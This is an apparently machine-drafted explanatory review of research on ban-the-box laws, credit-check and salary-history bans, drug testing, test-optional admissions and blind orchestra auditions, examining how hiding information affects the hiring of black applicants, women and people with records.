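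Dislike of black applicants can't easily explain why the gap was so small at these firms while they still had the box. It may explain part of the change after the box was removed, if some employers reject marginal candidates either for being black or for having a record. This would fit New Jersey, where white men gained and black men did not lose. This explanation still requires employers to assume that a white applicant probably has no record.

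Across the whole experiment, white applicants had a larger advantage in whiter neighbourhoods, and the estimates imply that black applicants would have the advantage in an entirely black one. Racial dislike among employers, or a wish to please customers who feel it, also fits this pattern. It's hard to see why beliefs about convictions would vary this much between neighbourhoods.

### Is it the conduct or the record?

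Agan and Starr's explanation concerns who employers think has a criminal record, not why employers object to one. On Doleac's account, a conviction is a rough sign of how someone will behave at work. If employers objected only for that reason, other evidence of the same behaviour should put them off just as much.

A later experiment, *Employer aversion to criminal records*, tested this. Its researchers describe the design on OnLabor, a labour law blog. Personnel managers judged hypothetical applicants whose criminal background check, social media posts, or both revealed illegal drug use. The managers were more reluctant to hire when the information came from a criminal record.

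Agan and Starr's data contain a hint of the same thing. Before the laws, employers that asked about records called back 8.4% of men with property convictions and 8.5% of men with drug convictions. Shops and restaurants presumably worry more about theft than drug possession, so the similar rates may mean that employers were reacting more to the word "felony" than to the crime itself.

Their reaction may still be rational. A conviction shows that the police and courts took the conduct seriously, which a social media post does not. Hiring someone with a conviction may also expose an employer to a negligent hiring lawsuit if that person later harms someone. Agan and Starr cite a nonrepresentative survey of personnel professionals in which just over half gave this liability as a main reason for background checks.

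The experiment also provides little evidence about race, because it concerns how managers react to a record they can see. It matters for ban the box because the hidden record that employers try to guess may carry a stigma without being a useful predictor of someone's work. If so, even employers who guess correctly would learn less than they think, and the case for letting them see the record is weaker than Doleac suggests.

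### Is the rule to blame?

NELP's more basic objection is that critics blame ban the box for employers' racism. NELP's *Ban-the-Box “Statistical Discrimination” Studies Draw the Wrong Conclusions* cites earlier experiments in which white applicants did better than otherwise identical black applicants, including one in which white men with records got more callbacks than black men without them. Emsellem and Avery say that employers who guess from race who has a criminal record are racially profiling applicants. They want the government to enforce the law against this and keep ban the box.

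This is mainly an argument about what to do, and it's compatible with Agan and Starr's result. Employers can be at fault for discriminating even if a law gives them more occasion to do it. Whether enforcement could stop employers from using race to guess who has a record is a separate question. Emsellem and Avery relied partly on the EEOC's 2012 guidance, which the agency has rescinded, but using race as a proxy for a record is still illegal under the Civil Rights Act.

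They also object that many of the first names and surnames belong to black people only 70% to 80% of the time. But each applicant had two such names, which together are a much stronger signal of race. They add that distinctively black names may suggest a poorer background, but that should also have hurt black applicants at firms with the box, where there was hardly any gap between black and white applicants.

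Emsellem and Avery's point about sample size is more serious. The 4,292 stores belonged to only 296 chains, and they estimate that about 80 chains both had the box and received applications before and after the law. The published article counts 71 chains that removed the box. Agan and Starr account for the grouping of stores into chains by calculating their standard errors by chain, and they note that local managers usually decide whom to call. But 71 is still a small number of companies, and a different set might have produced a different result.

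### How far the result extends

The triple difference assumes that, without the laws, the racial gap would have changed by the same amount at affected and unaffected firms. Agan and Starr sent only one round of applications before each law, so they cannot check this against earlier trends. But the rounds before and after each law were only about four months apart. Seasonal changes also probably don't explain the result, because the gap grew both in New Jersey, where the rounds went from winter to early summer, and in New York, where they went from summer to winter.

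The laws may also have affected the comparison group. They stopped all covered employers, including those that had never had the box, from asking about records at a first interview. If some of those without the box also began guessing from race who had a record, the estimate of 3.7 points is too low. The second round of applications went out less than three months, on average, after the laws took effect, so employers may have behaved differently later, once they had more experience interviewing people with records.

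Half the fictitious applicants had a conviction, a far higher share than among real men of that age. Agan and Starr apply the changes in the table above to the survey's conviction rates and predict that callback rates would fall by 1.7 percentage points for black men and rise by 1.1 for white men. About 70% of black men would need to have records for the group to break even. The prediction is no more reliable than the small changes it uses, and it covers only black and white men.

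Names would be a weaker signal of race in practice, since fewer than half of the black children in the birth records had a distinctively black first name. But real applications may reveal race in other ways, such as an address or school, which Agan and Starr kept neutral.

The experiment covers young men applying to private employers, mostly chains, in two neighbouring places. It records callbacks but not hires. An employer who interviews a man with a record may still reject him after the background check, so the results can't show whether the laws changed who has a job.

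## Did ban-the-box laws change who has a job?

Economists have used surveys and payroll data to test whether ban-the-box laws affect employment. Some studies compare groups in which many people have criminal records, and others follow people known to have one. The best-known result, a fall in employment among young black men, has not held up well.

### Using the dates of the laws

States and cities adopted ban-the-box laws at different times, so researchers can compare the change in employment in places that have just adopted one with the change over the same months in places that haven't. This removes the effect of national events such as recessions, but it assumes that employment in the two sets of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption may fail if, for example, a city adopts the law as part of a wider effort to find jobs for people with records.

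Researchers can also have trouble working out who a law covers. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, give the example of Baltimore, which adopted a law for its own jobs in 2007. Maryland adopted one for state jobs in 2013, and in 2014 the city extended its law to all employers with ten or more workers. Surveys often show only the metropolitan area where someone lives, so researchers count everyone in greater Baltimore as covered from 2007, including people who would never apply for a city job. Errors like this usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

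Most early laws applied only to government jobs. By Kaestner and Wang's count, 33% of men aged 25 to 34 without a bachelor's degree lived under a ban-the-box law in 2013, but only 3% under one that covered private employers. By 2019 the figures were 68% and 26%. Only about 5% of the young men in their data worked for state or local government.

### Young men without degrees

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. They controlled for each metropolitan area's existing trend and for monthly shocks to its region. After a law took effect, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) among black men and by 2.3 points (2.9%) among Hispanic men, and barely changed among white men. The result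 for Hispanic men is only marginally significant. For black men, the 95% confidence interval is a fall of about 0.5 to about 6.3 points.

Several details fit the idea that employers were guessing who had a recent conviction. Employment rose by 2.8 points among black men aged 35 to 64 without degrees, who are less likely to have a recent conviction. Young black men who were out of work became less likely to find a job, while those already in work did not lose their jobs. The overall estimate hardly changed, at 3.1 points, when Doleac and Hansen compared only places that eventually adopted a law.

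Other details are harder to believe. Employment among young black men without a high-school diploma fell by an estimated 14.9 percentage points, or a third, even though most of the laws covered only government jobs. Doleac and Hansen suggest that the campaigns for these laws also led private firms to drop the question, and that people with records may have wasted time applying for government jobs. These indirect effects would have to be large, because public-sector jobs account for only a quarter to a third of the overall loss among young black men.

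Doleac and Hansen repeated the analysis with the American Community Survey, which is much larger but annual. The effects were small and statistically insignificant, except for a marginally significant 1.3 percentage point fall in employment among black men when they used only data from 2008 onwards. They attributed the difference to a change in the survey's employment question in 2008 and to the difficulty of matching annual data to the dates of the laws.

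Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the coding of the laws and reanalysed both the Current Population Survey and the American Community Survey. The Current Population Survey still showed an effect of about the same size. The American Community Survey showed no significant effect, and the difference between the two results was itself statistically significant. They found no evidence that the surveys' weights or the kinds of people in them explained the difference, and only limited evidence that the timing of the surveys did. The lack of a significant effect in the American Community Survey is a good reason to doubt that the effect is real, because that survey is larger and had enough people in it to detect an effect of the size found in the Current Population Survey.

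Kaestner and Wang extended the Current Population Survey analysis to 2019 and separated the laws by the jobs they covered. The table shows the estimated change in employment, in percentage points, for black men aged 25 to 34 without a bachelor's degree.

| Type of law | 2004–2014 | 2014–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | −3.4 | +2.5 | −2.1 |
| State jobs only | −10.2 | +0.3 | −4.9 |
| Local government jobs only | −1.1 | +3.8 | −0.9 |
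| State and local government jobs | −2.6 | +5.8 | −1.2 |
| Extra effect of covering private employers | +2.5 | −2.8 | −1.2 |

In the top row, the early loss is marginally significant and the other two figures are not significant. The early loss comes mainly from laws that covered only state jobs. Kaestner and Wang call this implausible, because only about 2% of the men had state jobs to begin with. The loss also appeared only in areas with relatively few state workers, where such a law should matter least.

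One of their checks gives another reason for doubt. A hiring law shouldn't affect whether people have trouble walking or remembering things, so they tested whether the laws appeared to change disability rates. Between 2004 and 2014, disability among young black men rose by 5.3 points after state-only laws took effect, compared with an average rate of 6%, though they consider the results broadly reassuring. The rise could be chance, or the survey may have happened to reach less healthy men in those places, which would lower measured employment whatever the law did.

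The gain of 5.8 points under laws covering state and local jobs is also statistically significant, but not much more plausible. The survey includes so few black men in each place that estimates for particular kinds of law can be far too high or far too low. Even the estimate for all laws over the whole period is compatible with anything from a loss of about 4.6 points to a gain of about 0.4. Kaestner and Wang's results therefore don't show that the laws were harmless.

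### High-crime neighbourhoods and women

Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger used people's neighbourhoods as a rough guide to who had a record. They found that employment in high-crime areas rose by about 3.5% after ban-the-box laws took effect. Kaestner and Wang think this estimate is also too large, because few people have records even in these areas. If one worker in ten had a record and nobody else gained, employment among people with records would have to rise by 35% to produce that increase.

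Doleac and Hansen (2016), in *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, object to comparing high-crime neighbourhoods with low-crime ones. If employers respond to the laws by guessing who has a record, people without records are hurt, and many of them live in low-crime areas. The employment gap could therefore shrink even if nobody in high-crime areas gained.

Shoag and Veuger also found that employers began asking for more education and experience after the laws. Black men did better overall, while women, especially black women, did worse. Women are less likely than men to have convictions, so they may face more competition once records are hidden. The same thing happened to people without records in the invented example of the employer who ignored group labels. But Doleac and Hansen found no significant loss among women of any age or level of education, and employment rose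 by 3.2 points among young black women with degrees.

### People with criminal records

None of these studies had data on who had a criminal record. Two other studies did, and they examined laws in Massachusetts and Seattle that covered private as well as public employers. Neither found a clear gain in employment for people with records.

Jackson and Zhao (2017), in *The Effect of Changing Employers' Access to Criminal Histories*, linked criminal records to payroll data for 659,183 people in Massachusetts, where the law took effect in November 2010. They compared people who had a record before 2010 with people who got their first one only after March 2012. Employment in the first group fell by 2.4 points relative to the second. The loss grew from 1 point in the first quarter to 3.8 points a year and a half later. The theory predicts the opposite for people with records.

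However, the two groups were very different. People with older records were 41 on average, while the others were 27 and their employment was already rising faster. Jackson and Zhao gave more weight to people who resembled the other group, which made the two groups' employment trends before the law roughly parallel. But they had only three calendar quarters of data from before the law to check this. Rose (2020), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, suspects that the gap was already widening.

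Rose studied Seattle's law, which took effect in November 2013, using the records of about 300,000 people with convictions or arrests in Washington State. He compared people with records who worked in Seattle's county with those who worked elsewhere, people released from prison into the county with those released into other counties, and people on probation in the city with those on probation in other cities. None of the three comparisons showed a consistent benefit.

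The most precise figures are for people leaving prison. In the year after the law, their employment rose by 0.2 points relative to two neighbouring counties, with a standard error of 0.4. Rose counted some people as covered who worked outside the area. He calculates that this could have hidden up to about half of any effect, but doubling the estimate still gives only 0.4 points. Kaestner and Wang point out that the true uncertainty is larger than the standard error because only one city adopted the law.

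The results for government jobs are better. The economist Terry-Ann Craigie studied young adults with convictions, whose average age was 29. According to Kaestner and Wang's summary, ban the box made them 4 percentage points more likely to have a public-sector job, an increase of about 60%, and did not reduce their other employment. Before the study was published, CCRC, an organisation that follows the legal effects of convictions, reported a smaller figure, an increase of close to 40% in the odds of having such a job (*New National Study Finds Ban-the-Box Policies Generally Effective*). Craigie found no sign that the policies led public employers to rely on racial stereotypes, but told CCRC that the evidence was mixed once private jobs were included.

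Kaestner and Wang found no effect on public employment among young black men as a whole, but this doesn't contradict Craigie. If a fifth of the men had convictions and only those men's chance of a public job rose, by 4 percentage points, the average for the whole group would rise by 0.8 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero in the survey.

*Do Ban-the-Box Policies Increase the Hiring of Applicants with Criminal Records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found no such gain at one public employer, the University of Texas Medical Branch. In September 2014 the employer removed the question about criminal records from its forms, told interviewers not to ask about them, and limited the offences for which it would withdraw an offer. The study examined 22,946 applications that had led to a conditional offer, some before the change and some after. People with records became no more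 likely to receive an offer or to keep it after the background check. The study had no data on race. It also had no similar employer for comparison, so another change at the time could have hidden an effect.

### Why callbacks could change without a clear effect on employment

Even if the callback experiment's results were exactly right, the effect on employment might be too small for a survey to detect. Agan and Starr predicted that the callback rate for real black men would fall by 1.7 percentage points, which is about 15% of their callbacks at firms that dropped the question. Across all the employers in the experiment, most of which had no question to drop, the fall is between 5% and 6%.

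For a rough estimate of the effect on employment, suppose job offers fall by the same proportion. Doleac and Hansen's figures imply that about 67% of young black men without degrees had jobs before the laws, and they assume that 5.5% of those in work leave their jobs each month. Employment then stays level if 11% of the men without jobs find one each month. If that rate drops to 10.4%, employment eventually settles at about 65.4%, a loss of a little over 1 point. With Doleac and Hansen's standard error of 1.5 points, a loss has to be at least about 3 points to be statistically significant.

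By the same arithmetic, a 3.4-point loss would require jobless men's monthly chance of finding work to fall by about 14%. Doleac and Hansen say a 7% cut in hiring would be enough, and would produce the loss within 14 months. But as employment falls, fewer men have jobs to leave and more are looking for one, which they don't allow for.

Strong evidence supports **limited coverage** as an explanation. The callback experiment tested laws that covered private employers, but most men in the employment surveys lived in places with no law or with one that covered only government jobs. Kaestner and Wang estimate that extending a law to private employers led to a loss of 1.2 points over the whole period, but the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so we can't tell from this estimate whether the callback results carried over to jobs.

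**Weak compliance.** Kaestner and Wang cite a study that found 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still asked about criminal records on their application forms in 2016, and another 23% had replaced the question with a statement that they would require a background check. Compliance was much better among the employers in the callback experiment. Seattle investigated 184 employers in its law's first two years, but Rose found no clear gain there. Poor compliance may weaken some laws, but it doesn't explain these results.

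**Later checks.** An employer that checks backgrounds later may reject someone it has already interviewed. Rose cites a 2011 survey in which 97% of retailers said they screened applicants' backgrounds at some point. *Beyond the Record* (Porter, Gavin and colleagues, 2026), a British policy brief, describes experiments in which participants chose someone to hire and then learned that the person had a conviction. Many changed their minds, especially if the conviction was for a sexual offence.

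The Texas employer's figures suggest a smaller effect. Over the whole period, 43% of conditional offers to people with records led to a job, compared with 54% of offers to everyone else. Some of the difference may come from people turning down offers. Later checks can explain why people with records gain little from the laws. Black men without records would pass those checks, but they may never get an interview, so the checks can't protect them.

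**Tight labour markets.** Employers who are short of applicants are less able to reject people on a guess. Doleac and Hansen found larger losses among black men when national unemployment was higher, and Kaestner and Wang's estimates turned positive in 2014–2019, when unemployment was lower. Kaestner and Wang also cite research in which 40% to 60% of employers seemed willing to hire people with records, particularly when workers were scarce. But the laws also spread to more private employers after 2014, which may instead explain the change in Kaestner and Wang's estimates.

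Rose thinks the most likely reason Seattle's law had no effect is that people with records already avoided firms that require a clean one, so removing the question from those firms' forms didn't help them. After a first conviction, people in his data moved out of retail and health care and into lower-paid work such as food service and waste management. He also cites a survey in which 59% of firms said they rejected no more than 5% of applicants because of a conviction. Both facts fit his explanation, but people may have changed industries because employers kept rejecting them.

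Jackson and Zhao suggest that people with records in Massachusetts became choosier after the law because they expected better jobs. The largest losses were in restaurants and in administrative and support services, the industries that had employed the most people with records. In a separate interview study, Massachusetts employers said they had changed little except the application form. Jackson and Zhao had no data on which jobs people applied for or turned down, and they call their evidence only suggestive.

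Black men without records may also find work elsewhere after a firm turns them away. The laws would then change where they work, and perhaps how long they search, more than whether they have a job. None of these studies followed individual applicants from one employer to the next, so there is no direct evidence for this.

If Rose is right about where people apply, guessing from race who has a record is also less accurate than the callback experiment implies. The experiment's fictitious applicants were as likely to have a conviction at one store as at any other. At a real firm known for rejecting people with records, few people with records would apply, so an employer who turned away black men on suspicion of having one would be wrong about nearly all of those men.

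## Do bans on credit checks, drug tests, salary history and test scores have similar effects?

Lawmakers have tried to keep other facts from employers besides criminal records. *Ban the Black Box*, a 2019 law review article, groups ban the box with bans on credit checks and limits on asking women about their marital status. It argues that these laws share an "information-withholding problem", because employers who lack the facts will guess. If that is right, employers who start checking a fact should become more willing to hire people they had wrongly suspected.

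### Employers who check criminal records

*Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers* (Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, 2006) uses a survey of just over 3,000 employers in Atlanta, Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles between 1992 and 1994. At firms that checked criminal records, 24% of the latest hires for jobs that didn't require a degree were black, compared with 16% at firms that didn't check.

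But firms that checked also had more black applicants (37%, against 24% at firms that didn't check). The table shows how the estimate, in percentage points, changes as Holzer and colleagues adjust for differences between firms. The last column gives the extra effect of checking at firms that were unwilling to hire people with records. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Adjusted for | Effect of checking on black hiring | Extra effect at unwilling firms |
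|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.5 (1.6) | +5.8 (3.3) |
| Location | +4.3 (1.6) | +5.7 (3.3) |
| Location and black share of applicants | +3.9 (1.8) | +5.2 (3.7) |
| All of these, plus size, industry, recruitment and skills | −1.5 (2.2) | +7.4 (4.1) |

The overall effect disappears with the full set of adjustments, but the difference between willing and unwilling firms remains, though it is only marginally significant. That difference is the better test of proxy inference, since a firm willing to hire people with criminal records has no reason to guess who has one. In the final estimates, checking records lowered black hiring by about 6 points at willing firms and raised it by only 1.5 points at unwilling ones. Holzer and colleagues suggest that restricting access to records may harm more people than it helps, but these figures are not enough to support that.

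They also found signs that employers used gaps in work history as a proxy for a criminal record. Among firms that didn't check records, those unwilling to hire people with records were 20 to 24 points less likely than other firms to consider someone with a patchy work history. Among firms that did check, the difference was 8 to 13 points. The callback experiment in New Jersey and New York found no significant penalty for a gap, but its applicants had only one gap, of about a year.

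Employers choose whether to check criminal records, which makes their behaviour hard to interpret. Finlay (2009), in *Effect of Employer Access to Criminal History Data on the Labor Market*, therefore studied a change that employers did not choose, the decision by sixteen states to put the records of released prisoners online between 1997 and 2004. The states mostly did this when their technology allowed it. Finlay followed a national sample of people aged 18 to 25 who had told interviewers whether they had been in prison.

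After a state's records went online, former prisoners' wages fell by 8.7% relative to everyone else's, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Their employment fell by 5 points, but with a standard error of 3.5. So employers had not known about many of these records before they went online.

Putting records online should have helped people without records who resembled former prisoners. To test this, Finlay predicted each person's chance of having been in prison from traits an employer could see, such as race, schooling and work experience. Among people who had never been in prison, a 10-percentage-point higher predicted chance was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point gain in employment and a 1.1% loss in wages. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The data included only 38 observations of former prisoners in these states from before the records went online.

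Finlay studied the question again in 2014. According to Agan and Starr, the later study found that black people without records had better employment outcomes when records were open, but that the net effect on young black men appeared to be negative. Open records seem to have hurt young black men with records more than they helped those without. If hiding records simply reversed these effects, it would help young black men on average but hurt those without records.

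### Drug tests and job tests

A drug test also lets people prove a suspicion wrong. Among American workplaces with at least 50 employees, the share that tested for drugs rose from 16% in 1988 to 48% in 1993. Some states passed laws to encourage testing, for instance by cutting insurance costs for employers that tested, and others passed laws to restrict it. Wozniak (2014), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, compared 14 states that encouraged testing with 7 that restricted it and with the rest, which did neither.

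After a state encouraged drug testing, the share of less-skilled black men who worked in industries where testing was common rose by 7% to 10%, and their wages rose by 3% to 4%, relative to all the states that had not. Relative to just the states that restricted testing, the share rose by up to 30% and wages by about 12%. Where employers couldn't easily test, they seem to have hired white women instead of black workers.

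These are percentages of the original share, so a 10% rise would take a share of 30% to 33%. Wozniak told Mic that total employment among black men did not change (*New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing*). The men moved into larger firms with better pay and benefits, which would not show up in a count of who had a job.

The main weakness is that Wozniak couldn't see which employers tested for drugs. State figures on testing exist only for the 2000s. They show that reported testing grew after Louisiana passed a law to encourage it, but they don't clearly show whether restrictive laws reduced it.

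The result is surprising because race barely predicts drug use. In national surveys from 1990 to 2006, 13% of white people and 12% of black people reported using drugs in the past month. Among those without a college education, the figure was 19% for both. Wozniak cites research showing that people believe black people use drugs far more than white people do. An employer with accurate beliefs would have had no reason to use race as a proxy, so the gains probably came at least partly from correcting a false belief. Wozniak can't rule out the other possibility, that employers found black applicants harder to judge.

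A job test can leave black hiring unchanged even when black applicants score lower on it. A study by David Autor and David Scarborough, which Wozniak and Holzer et al. both describe, followed a national retail chain that began testing its applicants. Black applicants scored lower, by a margin that should have cut black hiring by almost 20%. Black hiring didn't fall, and the chain hired more productive workers than before. Managers had probably already been marking black applicants down by about as much as the test did.

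Holzer and colleagues' model accounts for both results. If employers judge the average difference between groups correctly, better information changes which black applicants they hire but not how many. If they exaggerate the difference, better information raises the number. (As the strict firm in the invented example shows, this can fail when an employer uses a cut-off.)

### Credit checks

In a 2010 survey, about 60% of employers said they checked the credit reports of at least some applicants. By 2021, eleven states had restricted these checks, usually with exemptions for jobs in finance or management. Critics of the checks expected the bans to help black applicants, who have poorer credit on average.

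Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, find the opposite. The bans lowered black job seekers' rate of finding work by 3 percentage points and raised newly hired black workers' rate of involuntary job loss by 4 points. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, put the fall in job-finding at 7 to 16 log points, or roughly 7% to 15%.

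They estimate that employers' other screening tools, such as interviews, are noisier for black applicants, with the standard deviation of the errors about 60% higher. A credit report therefore adds more to what an employer knows about a black applicant, and a ban removes more information, regardless of which group has better credit.

The reliability formula from Phelps's model shows how this works. Suppose that black and white applicants are equally good on average, and that an interview has a reliability of 0.5 for white applicants. Errors 60% larger would bring its reliability down to 0.28 for black applicants. Now add a credit report that is as accurate for everyone as the interview is for white applicants. The combined reliability is 0.67 for white applicants and 0.58 for black ones. If the average applicant is worth 45 and the employer hires anyone it estimates at 50 or more, applicants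 need these scores:

| | With credit report | Without |
|---|---|---|
| White applicant | 52.5 | 55 |
| Black applicant | 53.6 | 62.8 |

The ban raises the hurdle slightly for white applicants and much more for black applicants. If the employer's cut-off were below the average, the ban would favour black applicants instead.

Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the same laws because they look at the people the laws were meant to help. They used a national survey that followed households from 2008 to 2013 and asked whether they had recently failed to meet essential expenses. Among unemployed people who had, the bans raised the rate of finding work by about 28%. Friedberg and colleagues calculate that a typical person in this group found a job seven weeks sooner.

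To check that this wasn't luck, the study reassigned the bans to states at random 1,000 times. The real bans produced a stronger result than 96.7% of the fake ones. The gain appeared only among people whose last job was in an occupation the ban covered. It is harder to explain why, among people without money trouble, those from exempt occupations, where employers could still check credit, also found work faster.

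Among all unemployed people without money trouble, the estimated effect was close to zero but imprecise, and a small loss among them could cancel the whole benefit. Friedberg and colleagues calculate that the 28% increase would eventually raise employment among financially distressed people by about 2 percentage points. But these people are only 18% of the labour force, so a fall of less than half a point among everyone else would leave total employment unchanged.

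Friedberg and colleagues' survey included too few black job seekers in the states with bans to test Bartik and Nelson's result. The two findings are compatible if people with bad credit gained while black applicants with good credit lost. The findings on what happened after hiring are harder to reconcile. Friedberg and colleagues find that people with money trouble kept their new jobs longer under the bans. Bartik and Nelson find that black workers lost their new jobs more often, even though black job seekers are more likely to have money trouble. The choice of data also matters, because when Friedberg and colleagues applied the Current Population Survey's sampling rules to their own data, their estimate of the bans' overall effect moved closer to Bartik and Nelson's.

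Ballance, Clifford and Shoag found that after bans on employer credit checks, employment rose in neighbourhoods with very low credit scores and fell in those with slightly higher ones. Employers also asked for more education and experience, and young and black applicants did worse. The people who lost out were those an employer might easily mistake for someone with bad credit.

Credit reports may not matter enough to produce effects this large. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* finds that when a past bankruptcy disappears from someone's report, their credit score and borrowing rise, but the effect on their employment and earnings is a precisely estimated zero. Friedberg and colleagues reply that most former bankrupts still have poor reports afterwards, and that employers say they care more about debts in collection.

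The studies Friedberg and colleagues cite find little connection between credit reports and performance at work. If so, employers lose little by not seeing the reports, which helps explain why the new hires with money trouble did well. But the finding fits badly with Bartik and Nelson's explanation, in which employers learn something useful from the report that they would miss in an interview.

Friedberg and colleagues think credit bans helped their intended beneficiaries more than ban the box did because employers covered by a credit ban never see the report, so they can't reject someone over it later. But by the same reasoning, these employers have more reason to guess, since no later check will correct a mistake.

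### Salary history and unravelling

Salary-history bans stop employers from asking what applicants earn or used to earn. Supporters want to keep a woman's underpayment in one job from lowering her pay in the next. Unlike a credit report, however, a salary is easy for applicants to mention themselves.

Suppose five applicants earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and the employer treats a higher salary as a sign of a better worker. If nobody mentions pay, the employer assumes that each earns the average, $50,000. The two who earn more have a reason to say so. Once they do, the employer knows that the other three average $40,000, so the applicant earning $50,000 discloses too. The remaining two average $35,000, so the one earning $40,000 also discloses. Only the lowest earner is still silent, and the employer can infer from the silence that this applicant's salary is low.

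When applicants with good news volunteer it, employers infer that those who stay silent have bad news, so a ban on asking hides nothing. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that applicants can disclose easily, that employers believe them, and that applicants know how employers will interpret silence.

Unravelling stops early if some people never discuss their pay. Suppose there are two applicants at each salary, one who always stays silent and one who discloses whenever that helps. The process ends with seven silent applicants, who earn about $45,700 on average. Staying silent protects the applicants on $30,000 and $40,000, at the expense of the well-paid applicants who keep quiet on principle.

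In *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* (2020), Agan, Cowgill and Gee surveyed American workers and found that some would volunteer their salary, some would refuse to give it even if asked, and the largest group would give it only if asked. So a ban hides many salaries, at least until more people learn to volunteer them.

The same economists tested employers' reactions in *Salary History and Employer Demand* (2021), an experiment in which recruiters assessed more than 2,000 applications. Recruiters thought less of applicants who did not disclose their pay. They correctly expected women to disclose less often than men and penalised women less for not disclosing, so this proxy inference worked in women's favour.

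Applicants who disclosed high salaries got higher offers but fewer callbacks, because recruiters expected them to be expensive. That weakens the incentive to disclose. When Agan, Cowgill and Gee simulated a salary history ban, the gap between men's and women's salary offers shrank, and the share of women among those called back did not change. But the gap shrank partly because men's offers fell, and offers were lower overall.

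### Admissions tests

Many American colleges stopped requiring admissions test scores in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres. Test-optional colleges let applicants decide whether to send a score, while test-blind colleges ignore scores, as the University of California decided to do.

A test-optional policy would unravel if applicants understood how a college interprets a missing score, because almost everyone with a score would send it. In practice they have to guess, and a good applicant from a poor school may guess wrong. Suppose the students a college admits average 1,500 on the SAT, but applicants from one struggling school average 1,100. A student there who scores 1,400 may withhold her score because it is below 1,500, even though an admissions officer who compared it with her school's average would have been impressed. Without the score, the officer may assume she got 1,250.

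In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants from Disadvantaged Backgrounds*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found this pattern at an elite college. Among high-scoring disadvantaged applicants, about 10% of those who sent their scores were admitted, compared with about 3% of those who withheld them. Applicants who withheld good scores may have had weaker applications in other ways, so the gap may overstate how much sending them would have helped. Still, the gap is large, and it affects applicants the policy was supposed to help.

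A test-blind policy prevents applicants from withholding a score by mistake, but it also prevents a strong applicant from correcting a low expectation. The college has to rely on school grades, essays and the school's reputation, all of which may be proxies for family income. The theorem on banning tests implies that this can leave every group worse off when the college can take group identity into account. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine report that scores predicted first-year grades about equally well for richer and poorer students, and that school grades added little to the prediction. If admissions officers also find applications from unfamiliar schools harder to judge, Bartik and Nelson's argument implies that the test is most useful to applicants from those schools, even if their average score is lower.

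### Why the effects differ

Three things vary between these cases: how much the hidden fact predicts, which proxies remain, and whether applicants can reveal the fact themselves.

| Hidden fact | What it predicts | Likely proxies | Can applicants reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Disputed | Race, sex, gaps in work history | Not easily, if the form has no question |
| Drug use | Not measured in Wozniak's study | Race, though use is about equal | Not convincingly without an official test |
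| Credit history | Little about job performance | Race, age, education | Rarely, and the employer may not be allowed to use it |
| Past salary | What it will take to hire someone, and perhaps quality | Sex, previous employer | Yes |
| Admissions test score | First-year grades | School, family income | Yes if test-optional, no if test-blind |

Who is harmed by hiding a fact seems to depend on whether applicants can reveal it themselves. Black applicants who didn't use drugs had no good way to prove it until employers tested them, so the suspicion hurt them all. Applicants can choose to disclose their salaries and optional test scores, so the harm falls on those who don't. They may be modest, badly advised or unwilling to discuss their pay.

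A proxy can do harm even when it is inaccurate. Drug testing seems to have brought black men some of the largest gains in any of these studies, although race was almost useless for predicting drug use. A lawmaker therefore can't rule out harm just by checking that the remaining information is a poor predictor of the hidden fact, because employers may believe it is a good one.

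## When does hiding names and identities from evaluators work?

Unlike ban the box or a ban on credit checks, blinding hides only who the candidate is. When an orchestra puts a screen in front of a musician, the jury can't see who is playing but still hears the music. Evaluators should then have less reason to guess at a musician's ability from traits such as sex, because they can judge the playing directly.

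As Phelps's model implies, an evaluator with good evidence about each candidate has little need for the group label, and so little reason to guess it when it's hidden. But evaluators who dislike a group have a reason to guess however good the evidence is.

Hiding the label can still hurt the group it is meant to protect if evaluators were favouring that group, or if the evidence understates its members' ability. Suppose a faulty test takes 6 points off everyone in group A. A candidate from A scores 56 and one from B scores 60. An evaluator who knows about the fault and can see the labels corrects the 56 to 62 and picks the candidate from A. A blinded evaluator can't make that correction, so they pick the candidate from B, who is weaker.

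### Orchestra screens

Until about 1970, the music directors of the leading American orchestras largely chose the players themselves, mostly from the male students of a few teachers. Orchestras then began to advertise vacancies widely, and by the late 1980s most of them held the first round of auditions behind a screen. Some also rolled out a carpet so the jury couldn't recognise a woman's footsteps. Until about 1980, women made up no more than 12% of any of the five top-ranked orchestras, but they later made up 35% of the New York Philharmonic.

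*Orchestrating Impartiality* (Goldin and Rouse, 2000) uses eight orchestras' audition records from the late 1950s to 1995 to estimate how much the screen contributed. The records cover 7,065 musicians and 14,121 person-rounds (one musician playing in one round).

In a simple comparison, women did slightly worse than men in blind rounds and slightly better than men in the others, which seems to count against the screen. Goldin and Rouse suspect that the screen encouraged more women to audition, including weaker players, though they couldn't confirm this. An online experiment by Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, makes their explanation more plausible. In a simulated labour market for a coding task, hiding sex and age on résumés led more people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job to apply.

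Goldin and Rouse therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table gives the percentage who got through each round, with the number of person-rounds in brackets.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, with no semifinal to follow | 28.6% (112) | 19.3% (93) | 20.2% (247) | 22.5% (187) |
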